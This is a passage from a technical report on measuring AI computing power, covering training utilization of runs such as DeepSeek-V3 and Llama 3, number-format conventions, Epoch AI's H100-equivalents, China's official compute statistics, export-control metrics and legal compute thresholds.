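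Reflection had one restart per roughly 1,200 days of chip time, and Meta had one interruption per 1,900. At Reflection's rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop 83 times a day, or every 17 minutes, and would never get back to full speed. Larger runs therefore need either more reliable hardware or software that can keep running without the failed chips.

### DeepSeek-V3 worked through

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough information to calculate utilization from outside. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million H800-hours, not counting later stages. The usual rule gives

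$$\frac{6 \times 37\times10^{9} \times 14.8\times10^{12}}{2.664\times10^{6} \times 3600\ \text{s}} \approx 343 \text{ trillion FLOP/s per chip}$$

The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. It has slower links and weaker FP64, but the same BF16 and FP8 peaks of 989 and 1,979 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek-V3's training therefore reached 35% of the BF16 peak, or 17% of the FP8 peak.

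DeepSeek later published its own figures, which are higher because they include attention. A language model's token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so almost half of the attention matrix is unnecessary, and efficient software skips it. Some developers count the whole matrix anyway:

| Operations counted | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
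| Parameters only | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| Parameters and the necessary half of attention | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Parameters and all of attention | 432 | 44% | 22% |

The three speeds are consistent. Half of the attention matrix accounts for the difference of 47 trillion between the last two rows. Subtracting the other half too leaves 338 trillion, which is within 2% of the outside estimate.

None of these figures seems to include time lost to failures. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to exactly 2.664 million chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. The speed it measured on 2,048 chips, 272.8 billion tokens a day, gives nearly the same total. Either the run hardly ever stopped, or DeepSeek calculated the hours from its steady speed. DeepSeek does say that the run needed no rollbacks.

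The more important ambiguity is the format. DeepSeek ran most of the matrix multiplications in FP8 but published its MFU relative to the BF16 peak. Multiplying the 39% by the FP8 peak would give 770 trillion FLOP/s, twice the true speed. Neither peak is quite right for a run that mixes formats. An alternative is to calculate how long the work would take if each operation ran at the peak of its own format. With attention in BF16 and everything else in FP8, it would take 343/1,979 + 42/989, or about 22%, of the actual time.

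So an MFU without its number format can't be used to estimate speed or compute. Many researchers now divide by the BF16 peak whatever format they train in. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, always does so. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* calls its measure "BF16 MFU" and warns that it doesn't show how fully the FP4 circuits are used. Dividing by the BF16 peak makes runs in different formats easy to compare, since a higher value on the same chip always means faster training. But the value is no longer a share of what the hardware can do. The FP4 peak of a GB300 is six times its BF16 peak, so an FP4 run could have a BF16 MFU above 100%.

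Even when the format is clear, smaller differences in the calculation remain. Reflection divides by a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, but Nvidia's figures for the rack version of the chips imply 2,500 trillion, which would lower Reflection's result from 21% to 19%. For TPUs, *CCL-Bench 1.0* divides the work by only the time when counted operations were running, so a chip that spends half its time waiting can still score well.

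### Published training speeds

The speed per chip in model FLOP is the safest figure to compare, because it doesn't depend on a choice of peak. Here the shares use the dense peaks from Nvidia's specifications, with 2,500 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 5,000 in FP8 for the GB300:

| Run | Chips | Main format | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
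| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 400 | 40% | — |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2,048 H800 | FP8 | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Models in *Deep Ignorance*, 2025 | 128 H100 | BF16 | 558 | 56% | — |
| Nvidia's 2-trillion-parameter test, 2026 | 12,288 GB300 | FP8 | 1,060 | 42% | 21% |
| Beam, main training, 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 473 | 19% | — |
| Beam, sequences of 32,000 tokens | not stated | BF16 | 308 | 12% | — |
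| Beam, sequences of 512,000 tokens | not stated | BF16 | 173 | 7% | — |
| Beam, reinforcement learning | about 10,500 GB300 | not stated | not published | — | — |

FP8 has helped less than its peak rate suggests. DeepSeek's chips did no more useful work per second in FP8 than Meta's did in BF16, though DeepSeek had slower links and a mixture-of-experts model, which needs more communication. Nvidia's GB300 test reached 2.7 times the speed per chip of Meta's H100s, while the peak rate in the format used was five times as high.

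The two GB300 results from 2026 differ by a factor of 2.2. Part of the gap comes from the number format. Nvidia's model also has 130 billion active parameters, compared with Beam's 23 billion, so its chips do more arithmetic for each token. In addition, Fan and colleagues timed tuned software and took the median speed of their run, while Reflection trained a model to completion. Even in the Nvidia test, each chip became 8% slower when Fan and colleagues doubled the number of chips from 6,144 to 12,288 without enlarging the batch of data. I'd treat 1,060 as about the best that a developer could reach with FP8 on this hardware, and Beam's average as an example of the speed a first large run can reach.

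The values for Beam's long sequences are low partly because Reflection doesn't count attention operations. These made up only 2% of the total in the main training run, but they grow with sequence length. At 512,000 tokens, the chips probably did a good deal of necessary work that the 7% figure doesn't include.

FP4 is missing from the table because no developer appears to have published a sustained speed for a large FP4 run. Reflection doesn't give an MFU for its reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, but its chip counts allow a rough estimate. That estimate belongs with the utilization of whole fleets.

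### Training on supercomputers and CPUs

Several groups have trained language models on machines built mainly for scientific simulation. Dash and colleagues, in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023), reached 32% of the 16-bit peak with a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 of Frontier's GPUs. Singh and colleagues (2024) tested their training software, AxoNN, on three supercomputers with up to 32,768 GPUs, counting each half of Frontier's AMD chips as one:

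| Machine | GPUs | Sustained 16-bit speed, PFLOP/s | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlmutter (United States) | 4,096 A100 | 620 | 49% |
| Alps (Switzerland) | 6,144 GH200 | 1,423 | 23% |
| Frontier (United States) | 32,768 half-MI250X | 1,381 | 22% |

These shares may not all be strictly MFU, because operation counts for supercomputers often include recomputed operations. They also come from short speed tests. Still, a GPU supercomputer can reach a share of peak within about a factor of two of a commercial AI cluster's, even if that share is well below the 51–82% that the fastest machines reach on HPL.

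The best example of a finished model is Apertus, which Swiss public institutions trained on Alps, a supercomputer for science. Its developers report training the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens using about 6 million GPU-hours. That works out to roughly 290 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 30% of the BF16 peak. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how engineers had to remove storage bottlenecks and stabilize the network before the machine could support such a long run.

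Hatanpää and colleagues (2025) trained a weather model called AERIS on about 10,000 of Aurora's nodes, at a sustained 10.2 EFLOP/s in mixed precision. That is close to Aurora's HPL-MxP score of 11.6 EFLOP/s. AERIS is a transformer, though not a language model. At 10.2 EFLOP/s, the reference run would take a year and a half.

There is much less evidence for CPUs. A Japanese group trained the 13-billion-parameter Fugaku-LLM on 380 billion tokens using 13,824 of Fugaku's nodes. This took about 3e22 FLOP, a 17,000th of the reference run. Reflection's cluster would do the same amount of work in about five hours at its average speed over the whole run. Fugaku-LLM shows that training on CPUs works, but its developers don't appear to have published the share of peak speed they reached.

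The only published training on LineShine seems to be of models that predict the forces between atoms. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* describes training models with over a billion parameters on a machine of 20,480 nodes with PyTorch, the standard AI software. These models do different arithmetic from a language model, so their speed would be a weak guide to how fast LineShine could train one. Nobody has shown that LineShine can reach 30% of its FP16 peak on a language model, the share that good GPU systems reach. If it did, it would sustain 3.3 EFLOP/s and need almost five years for the reference run.

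### From one job to a whole fleet

An MFU describes the chips assigned to one job while that job runs. To estimate the speed achieved across all the chips an organization owns, one also needs to know how many are in use and for what kind of work.

Operators often report how many of their chips are assigned to jobs, but an assigned chip can still do very little arithmetic. Kokolis and colleagues (2024) found that jobs occupied more than 80% of the capacity of two Meta research clusters, which had 24,000 A100s in total. Reflection assigned 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack to its main job and kept 8 as spares. Multiplying 64/72 by the 77% of time that was productive and the 18% MFU gives 12% of the racks' BF16 peak. The true figure is somewhat higher, because Reflection ran less important jobs on the spares.

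Running models uses an even smaller share of peak speed than training them. To generate one token in BF16, a chip reads 2 bytes for each active parameter and performs 2 FLOP with them, or one operation per byte. The accelerators in CNIS would reach 1.8 trillion FLOP/s on such work, or 0.4% of their FP16 peak. Processing many requests together lets the chip use each parameter several times per read, but the chip must also read each request's stored context.

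Reinforcement learning combines training with a large amount of this work, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. Reflection used 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs to generate attempts for every GPU that trained the model, so only 16–20% of its roughly 10,500 GPUs did any training. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. If the model trains once on every token it generates, the whole fleet does 8 FLOP for every 6 done by the training GPUs, and the fleet's utilization is 21–27% of the training GPUs' utilization. If the training GPUs ran at 14%, as in Beam's training on sequences of 32,000 tokens, the fleet would reach only 3–4% of its BF16 peak. The real figure could differ a lot, since some attempts never reach training and the model also reads text that it didn't write. But as developers move more of their computing to reinforcement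 learning, an MFU from ordinary training will increasingly overstate their chips' average utilization.

Published utilization figures for ordinary servers measure how busy the processors are, not how many FLOP they perform. In an older study, from 2007, Google engineers Barroso and Hölzle found that servers spent most of their time at 10–50% of maximum utilization. A third-generation Xeon core can do 64 FP32 operations per cycle, so a program that does one addition per cycle keeps the core fully busy at 1.6% of its peak speed. A server that runs such programs 30% of the time averages 0.5% of its peak.

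Whether such low figures should reduce an estimate depends on what the estimate is for. An estimate of how much computing the world does in a year has to account for idle time and inefficient programs. Governments that want to know what someone could do with uncounted hardware should instead use the share of peak speed that the hardware would reach on a training job. They should leave out the fleet's current utilization, because a server that is idle 70% of the time has spare capacity for training.

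## How published totals and legal rules count operations

Most published totals of computing power add up peak rates, but they still differ by large factors because they use different number formats and count different devices. Lawmakers who limit the size of a training run only have to define an operation, while those who limit chips or data centers also have to account for the number format.

### Epoch AI's H100-equivalent

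For a whole stock of chips, Epoch AI's unit gives this sum of dense peak rates:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \sum_i N_i \times \frac{\text{8-bit peak of chip } i}{1{,}979 \text{ trillion operations per second}}$$

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) gives the world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which comes to 3.0e22 OP/s at 8 bits. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts.

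Companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI infers the numbers from revenue, company disclosures and analysts' reports. Its table from late January adds up to about 18 million H100-equivalents, including partial figures for the last quarter of 2025:

| Chip | Sold, millions | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 4.3 | 1.00 | 4.3 |
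| Nvidia B200 | 1.6 | 2.53 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia B300 | 0.9 | 2.53 | 2.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | 2.3 | 0.93 | 2.1 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| All others | | | 2.6 |

The table starts in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the other makers, so it leaves out older chips, such as nearly all V100s. It also counts chips when their makers sell them, which can be months before anyone switches them on, and never removes worn-out chips. Epoch AI considers wear negligible because the stock grows so fast. Quarterly sales, measured in H100-equivalents, have grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

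Epoch AI later estimated that the stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The January table has 12.6 million H100-equivalents up to June 2025, so the total would have reached about 33 million by mid-2026. This figure is rough because Epoch AI may have since revised its earlier estimates. In September 2026, Epoch AI put Nvidia's sales alone at over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The January table has 11.4 million for Nvidia, but only through late October.

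Epoch AI uses 8-bit rates, but its total would hardly change if it used 16-bit rates. Most AI chips, including the H100, run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so their ratio to the H100 is the same in both formats. An exception is AMD's MI250X, which peaks at 383 trillion operations per second in both FP16 and INT8, so it counts as 0.39 of an H100 at 16 bits but only 0.19 at 8 bits. Google's TPU v4 is also no faster at 8 bits. Such chips make up less than 0.5% of the table's total.

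The choice of precision will matter more as developers install Rubin chips. According to preliminary specifications, one Rubin chip is equivalent to 8.8 H100s in FP8 but only 4.0 in BF16. A total in H100-equivalents will therefore grow faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit for the same chips.

The unit is also a poor measure of how well a chip runs finished models. An H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15 of an H100. Pilz and colleagues note that it can match the H100 on some of this work because it reads memory quickly. China's 1.5 million H20s therefore appear in the table as 220,000 H100s, which is reasonable for training but much too low for some other uses.

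H100-equivalents can also be estimated from electricity use. OpenAI disclosed that it used about 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divided this power among the chips that Nvidia had been selling and estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million. The conversion from power depends on the hardware, since one megawatt supports about 945 H100-equivalents with a late-2025 mix of Nvidia chips but only about 750 with Trainium2.

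### Why Pilz and colleagues count at 16 bits

Pilz and colleagues considered ranking AI supercomputers by the highest rate each could reach at 32, 16 or 8 bits, but decided against it for two reasons. In the early 2020s, some systems had fast 8-bit circuits, but developers didn't yet widely use 8-bit numbers for training, so the ranking would have overstated how powerful these systems were in practice. Extending a trend based on the highest rate to 2030 would also imply that training will keep moving to shorter formats, which they did not want to predict.

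They chose 16 bits instead, which 92% of the systems in their analysis support. The drawback, as they acknowledge, is that a 16-bit trend leaves out whatever companies gained by moving to 8 bits. Their appendix gives the yearly growth under each convention, so readers can see how much the choice matters:

| Growth factor per year, 2019 to March 2025 | 16-bit | 8-bit (from July 2021) | Highest of 32, 16 and 8 bits |
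|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of leading systems | 2.54 | 2.60 | 2.55 |
| 90% interval | 2.35–2.74 | 2.31–2.93 | 2.34–2.78 |
| Number of chips | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.46 |
| Performance per chip | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| Performance of leading private systems | 2.69 | 3.17 | 3.00 |

The 8-bit trend starts later because Pilz and colleagues waited until 50 systems supported the format.

For all leading systems together, the three growth rates are practically the same, but the explanation for the growth depends on how performance is measured. At 16 bits, more chips and faster chips contribute equally, while faster chips contribute more when performance is measured by the highest rate. The choice of measure also affects the growth rate for company-owned systems. Over five years, growth by a factor of 2.69 a year multiplies performance by 141, and growth by a factor of 3.00 a year multiplies it by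 243. The intervals for these two rates overlap, so the true difference could be smaller.

Counting only 16-bit performance can also leave some hardware out of a total. The dataset includes 160,000 MT-3000s, Chinese chips for scientific supercomputers, and gives them 0.0% of total 16-bit performance. Its 830,000 H100s and H200s make up 76.6%, which implies a total of about 1,070 EFLOP/s. For the MT-3000s to round to 0.0%, each would have to run at less than 3.4 trillion FLOP/s, slower than a third-generation Xeon in FP32. That is implausibly slow for a supercomputer chip, so the dataset probably has no 16-bit rate for the MT-3000 and counts it as zero. This makes little difference to a study of AI supercomputers, but an estimate of the capacity outside AI accelerators that did the same would omit some of the machines of most interest.

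### China's two series

At the end of 2024, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) counted 280 EFLOPS of computing power nationwide, including 90 EFLOPS for AI. The market research firm IDC counted 725 EFLOPS for AI alone. Both report "intelligent computing power" in EFLOPS, but they use different number formats and probably count different sets of machines.

The official approach goes back to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) adds up three parts:

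- General computing is the number of servers shipped in each of the past six years, multiplied by the average speed of a server in that year. CAICT states this part in FP32.
- AI computing uses the same formula for AI accelerators, "converted to FP32".
- Supercomputing comes mainly from TOP500 data and is also converted to FP32.

For 2020 this gives a world total of 429 EFLOPS, made up of 313 for general computing, 107 for AI and 9 for supercomputers. China's total was 135 EFLOPS, including 56 for AI. The count leaves out personal computers, phones and edge devices (small computers that process data near its source).

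"Converted to FP32" could refer to a chip's speed on its FP32 circuits or to half its 16-bit speed. For an A100, the peak rates are 19.5 trillion FLOP/s by the first method and 156 trillion by the second. CAICT's later figures allow a rough test of which it uses. Its *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025) gives China 435 EFLOPS for 2023, two thirds of it for AI, and reports that companies shipped 1.14 million AI servers there in six years. Dividing the AI share by those shipments gives about 250 trillion FLOP/s per server. A server with eight A100s would have 156 trillion by the first method or 1,248 trillion by the second. CAICT's average is much closer to the first, which suggests that it mostly uses the speed of the FP32 circuits, although servers with fewer or weaker accelerators could also explain the low average.

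MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) doesn't name a number format, but its glossary implies FP32. The glossary equates one EFLOPS with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, 500,000 server processors or two million laptops. Tianhe-2A has a peak of about 0.1 EFLOP/s in FP64 and twice that in FP32, so five of them provide about half an EFLOP/s in FP64 and one in FP32. The comparison, which CAICT had used in 2021, also implies 2 trillion FLOP/s per server processor, a plausible FP32 average for a stock that includes many old chips.

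Even within the official figures there are two different counts. One covers data centers in operation, and the other covers all the devices shipped in six years. CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2023) gives both for 2022, and the 2025 publication does so for 2023:

| Series, in EFLOPS | Format | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT and MIIT, data centers in operation | FP32 | 180 | 230 | 280, of which AI 90 |
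| CAICT, devices shipped in six years | FP32 | 302 | 435, of which AI about 290 | — |
| IDC, AI only | FP16 | — | about 417 | 725 |

The ministry's figures follow the first row. Its action plan set targets of 220 EFLOPS for 2023, 260 for 2024 and 300 for 2025, with AI's share rising from 25% to 35%. China was ahead of the plan in 2024, with 280 EFLOPS and an AI share of 32%.

IDC's 2024 figure comes from a report it wrote with the Chinese server maker Inspur. AI computing grew 74.1% that year and general computing grew 20.6%, according to a news report by 谷 (Gu Yekai). The AI growth rate implies a 2023 figure of about 417 EFLOPS. IDC and Inspur forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for AI in 2025.

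No single factor converts one series into the other. For 2024, IDC's AI figure is eight times the ministry's, but for 2023 it is 1.4 times CAICT's device count. On recent Nvidia chips, the 16-bit peak is about 15 times the FP32 peak, so the difference in format alone could produce a larger gap than either of these. Some of the difference must come from which machines each organization counts and how it rates them.

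A page on the Shenzhen government's website appears to combine figures measured at different precisions. It puts China's AI computing at 748 EFLOPS, or 35% of the national total. The 748 EFLOPS fits IDC's FP16 series, which stood at 725 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. The 35% fits the ministry's FP32 series, where it was the target for 2025. If both were true, China would have a total of 2,137 EFLOPS, more than seven times what the ministry reported for the end of 2024, and 1,389 EFLOPS of this would come from ordinary servers and supercomputers. CAICT's figures for 2023 imply about 6.6 trillion FLOP/s per ordinary server, so the country would need some 210 million of them, but companies had shipped only about 22 million there in six years.

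Mixing the series also distorts international comparisons. Epoch AI's January table shows 6.9 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2024, or about 6,800 EFLOP/s at 16 bits. IDC's figure would give China 11% of that, close to the 15% that Pilz and colleagues found in their dataset for March 2025. Dividing the ministry's 90 EFLOPS by the same total would give only 1.3%, while CAICT credited China with 52% of the world's AI computing in 2020. Pilz and colleagues warn that Chinese announcements of single systems often omit the number format too, so adding up individual data centers doesn't avoid the problem.

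### Weighting operations by length

US export controls avoid choosing one format by giving longer numbers more weight. Since 2023, the rules for advanced chips have used total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition), in trillions per second. Doubling it gives the rate on a normal specification sheet. The rules use the dense rate and the format that gives the highest result.

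For the H100, TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824 in BF16 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in FP8. The two are nearly equal because halving the length of the numbers doubles the H100's speed. TPP therefore measures roughly how many bits' worth of numbers a chip can process per second. A third-generation Xeon has a TPP of 164 in FP64, FP32 and INT8 alike, because its vector units handle a fixed number of bits at a time.

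The score still depends on the number format when a chip's designer favors one format over the others. LineShine's LX2 processor scores about 3,860 in FP64, FP32 and FP16, but about 7,700 in INT8. The main US threshold is 4,800, so if the LX2 were an American chip, it would exceed the threshold only because of its INT8 score.

An older measure would rank these chips very differently. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which export controls on whole computers have used since 2006, counts only additions and multiplications of numbers with at least 64 bits:

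$$\text{APP} = \sum_i W_i \times R_i$$

$R_i$ is the 64-bit peak of processor $i$ in trillions of operations per second. The weight $W_i$ is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. To qualify as a vector processor, a chip needs registers that hold at least 64 numbers of 64 bits each. The Xeon's hold eight, so it gets 0.3 despite its vector units. The same weight applies to the other chips here:

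| Chip | FP64 rate × 64 | 16-bit rate × 16 | 8-bit rate × 8 | TPP | APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 4,290 | 15,820 | 15,830 | 15,830 | 20 |
| LineShine's LX2 | 3,860 | 3,860 | 7,700 | 7,700 | 18 |
| Nvidia A100 | 1,250 | 4,990 | 4,990 | 4,990 | 5.9 |
| Xeon, 4th generation | 230 | 1,840 | 1,840 | 1,840 | 1.1 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 100 | 6,700 | 6,700 | 6,700 | 0.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 90 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 (FP4) | 0.4 |

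The LX2's APP nearly equals the H100's and is 43 times the B300's, but the B300's TPP is almost eight times the LX2's. APP made sense when governments worried mainly about weapons simulations, which need FP64. It is nearly useless for AI because a chip with no FP64 circuits, such as Google's TPU, scores zero.

The precision of the running sum also matters under the US rules, which exempt chips not designed or marketed for data centers only if they score below 4,800. The RTX 5090 scores 6,700 with 16-bit sums and 3,350 with 32-bit sums. The rules use the highest score, so the card doesn't qualify for the exemption.

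Weighting by length is an old idea. Before APP, export controls used Composite Theoretical Performance, which multiplied each rate by 1/3 + (bit length)/96. The measures value one operation like this, compared with an FP64 operation:

| Measure | FP64 | FP32 | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count of operations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Composite Theoretical Performance | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
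| TPP | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| APP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TPP can also measure a whole stock of chips. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the US government issued in January 2025 and withdrew that May, would have capped many countries' imports at 790 million TPP through 2027. That cap equals about 50,000 H100s or 13,000 B300s. The B300s would have a third less FP8 capacity than the H100s, because TPP scores the B300 on FP4. A B300 counts as 3.8 H100s in TPP but 2.5 in Epoch AI's unit.

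### Thresholds for training runs

Laws on AI training use a plain count of operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also set the threshold at 1e26 operations and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

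Under both laws, an FP4 operation counts as much as an FP64 operation, so a developer can't get below the threshold by switching to lower-precision numbers.

The Californian definition leaves a bigger gap on repeated work, because it doesn't separate model FLOP from the operations the chips perform. Full recomputation of activations adds about a third to the work, so a run of 7.5e25 model FLOP reaches the threshold of 1e26 operations on the hardware. The reference run is five times the threshold in model FLOP alone, but whether a model near the threshold exceeds it could depend on whether its developer recomputes activations to save memory.

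The EU's AI Act counts only floating-point operations toward its systemic-risk threshold of 1e25 FLOP, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use 1e23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The Act sets no minimum precision, so FP8 and FP4 operations count in full. It is less clear whether INT8 operations count. Read literally, the Act would exclude most of the arithmetic in an INT8 training run. But it describes floating-point numbers as fixed-precision integers scaled by an exponent, and INT8 training also combines integers with scale factors, so a regulator could argue that an INT8 block with a power-of-two scale factor fits that description. No developer is known to have trained a frontier model in INT8, so the question is theoretical for now.

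Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's figure should be accurate to within 30%, whether the provider counts operations or estimates them from the hardware. Mixing up the BF16 and FP8 peaks in the hardware method causes a twofold error, enough to put the estimate for a 6e24 FLOP run above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

The number format matters much more in rules about capacity. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical maximum of 1e20 integer or floating-point operations per second for AI training. The order did not name a format. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s in BF16 but 51,000 in FP8. It takes 40,000 B300s in BF16 but fewer than 7,000 in FP4. The same cluster could therefore fall above or below the threshold, depending on the format used to rate it.

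A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, handles this more carefully. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP, a 500th of the reference run, and require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents. It defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 or a TPP of 15,840. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring, would take five years to reach the 1e24 FLOP limit at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

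The two halves of that definition agree for an H100, since 990 × 16 is 15,840, but not for every chip. An LX2 counts as 0.24 of an H100 by its FP16 rate and 0.49 by its TPP. If the limit applied to all processors, monitoring would start at 66 LX2s by FP16 rate and at 33 by TPP. A cluster of about 140 fourth-generation Xeons would also reach the limit, so many ordinary server rooms would be counted. Negotiators would have to decide whether the definition covers only AI chips and, if it also covers CPUs, whether to rate them by their INT8 speed.

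## The world total recalculated under each convention

The quickest way to estimate the computing power of the world's AI hardware in any number format is to treat Epoch AI's total of 15 million H100-equivalents as 15 million real H100s. At dense peak rates, that many H100s would reach 3.0e22 OP/s at 8 bits and 1.5e22 FLOP/s in BF16, but only 1.0e21 FLOP/s in FP32 or FP64. The 8-bit and BF16 figures are good estimates for the chips that companies bought. The FP64 figure is about 2.5 times too high, because H100-equivalents compare chips only by their 8-bit speed, and most of the chips in the total are much slower than the H100 in FP64.

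### The actual mix of accelerators

Epoch AI's count by chip type, which ends in late 2025, includes about 20.7 million chips worth 18.1 million H100-equivalents. Multiplying the number of chips of each type by that type's peak rate in a given format, then adding the results, gives the total for that format. The count doesn't include FP32 or FP64 rates, so these come from the makers' specifications. Google's chips count as zero in the FP32 total because Google gives no FP32 rating. Huawei's also count as zero because there is no reliable rate for them, though their true rate is certainly higher. In FP64, Amazon's chips count as zero too.

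| Chips | Share of 8-bit total | Share of FP32 total | Share of FP64 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 24% | 24% | 59% |
| Nvidia B200 | 22% | 11% | 13% |
| Nvidia B300 | 13% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Nvidia H20 and H800 (for China) | 2% | 6% | 0.3% |
| AMD, all types | 6% | 10% | 24% |
| Amazon, all types | 10% | 41% | 0 |
| Google and Huawei, all types | 21% | 0 | 0 |

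AMD supplies little of the 8-bit speed but almost a quarter of the FP64 speed. Its MI300X peaks at 163 trillion FLOP/s in FP64 on its matrix units, 2.4 times the H100's rate. Amazon's large share in FP32 comes from Trainium2, which Amazon rates at 181 trillion FLOP/s in that format, compared with 67 trillion for the H100. Amazon's chip counts are also among the least certain. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that there are 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips, and that range alone moves the FP32 total by about 7% either way.

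For the same 15 million H100-equivalents, the shortcut and the actual mix compare like this:

| Format | 15 million real H100s | 15 million H100-equivalents in the actual mix | Shortcut ÷ actual mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 3.0e22 | 3.0e22 | 1.0 |
| BF16 | 1.5e22 | 1.5e22 | 1.0 |
| FP32 | 1.0e21 | 1.0e21 | 1.0 |
| FP64 | 1.0e21 | 4.1e20 | 2.5 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* argues that the choice of format mostly doesn't matter, and in BF16 the shortcut is off by only 0.3%. The shortcut also works in FP32, but only because Amazon's fast chips happen to offset Google's and Huawei's chips, which count as zero. If Amazon's chips also counted as zero, the shortcut would be 1.7 times too high.

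The error in FP64 doesn't depend much on whether the estimator uses matrix or vector rates. Vector rates are half the matrix rates for the A100, the H100 and most of AMD's chips, and using them makes the shortcut's estimate 2.2 times too high.

### Server processors and gaming cards

Public counts of server processors and gaming GPUs are much poorer than those of AI chips, so the other two rows of the world total use round numbers. All of these are assumptions:

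- There are 100 million server processors in use. They have half as many cores as the two Xeons worked out earlier, and 20% of them have matrix units like the fourth-generation Xeon's.
- There are 200 million gaming GPUs in use. On average they run at a seventh of the RTX 5090's speed in every format, which is 15 trillion FLOP/s in FP32.

The average server processor then peaks at 2.8 trillion FLOP/s in FP32. This is within the range implied by China's official figures for 2023, which is about 2 to 3.3 trillion if an ordinary server has two processors.

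The BF16 total uses the gaming cards' slower rate, with running sums kept in FP32, because training needs FP32 sums. For processors without BF16 circuits, it uses the FP32 rate. The 8-bit total uses each chip's faster 8-bit rate, as Epoch AI's unit does.

The last column of the world total estimates achieved speed in training, assuming that accelerators reach 35% of their BF16 peak, gaming GPUs 30% and server processors 20%. The accelerator figure is a little below the best-documented large runs and well above Reflection's Beam. There are no published utilization figures for large language-model runs on gaming GPUs or server processors. These speeds describe each machine working on a training job suited to it, not all of them working on one model.

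### The recalculated total

All figures are in operations per second, and the accelerators are the 18.1 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count by chip type:

| | FP64 peak | FP32 peak | BF16 peak | 8-bit peak | Achieved in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 4.9e20 | 1.2e21 | 1.8e22 | 3.6e22 | 6.3e21 |
| Server processors | 1.4e20 | 2.8e20 | 1.4e21 | 3.1e21 | 2.7e20 |
| Gaming GPUs | 4.7e19 | 3.0e21 | 6.0e21 | 2.4e22 | 1.8e21 |
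| Total | 6.8e20 | 4.5e21 | 2.5e22 | 6.3e22 | 8.3e21 |
| Share outside accelerators | 27% | 73% | 29% | 43% | 25% |

The total is 93 times as large at 8 bits as in FP64. The share outside accelerators is highest in FP32 and about equally low in FP64 and BF16, so it doesn't shrink steadily as numbers get shorter, even though accelerators are built for short numbers.

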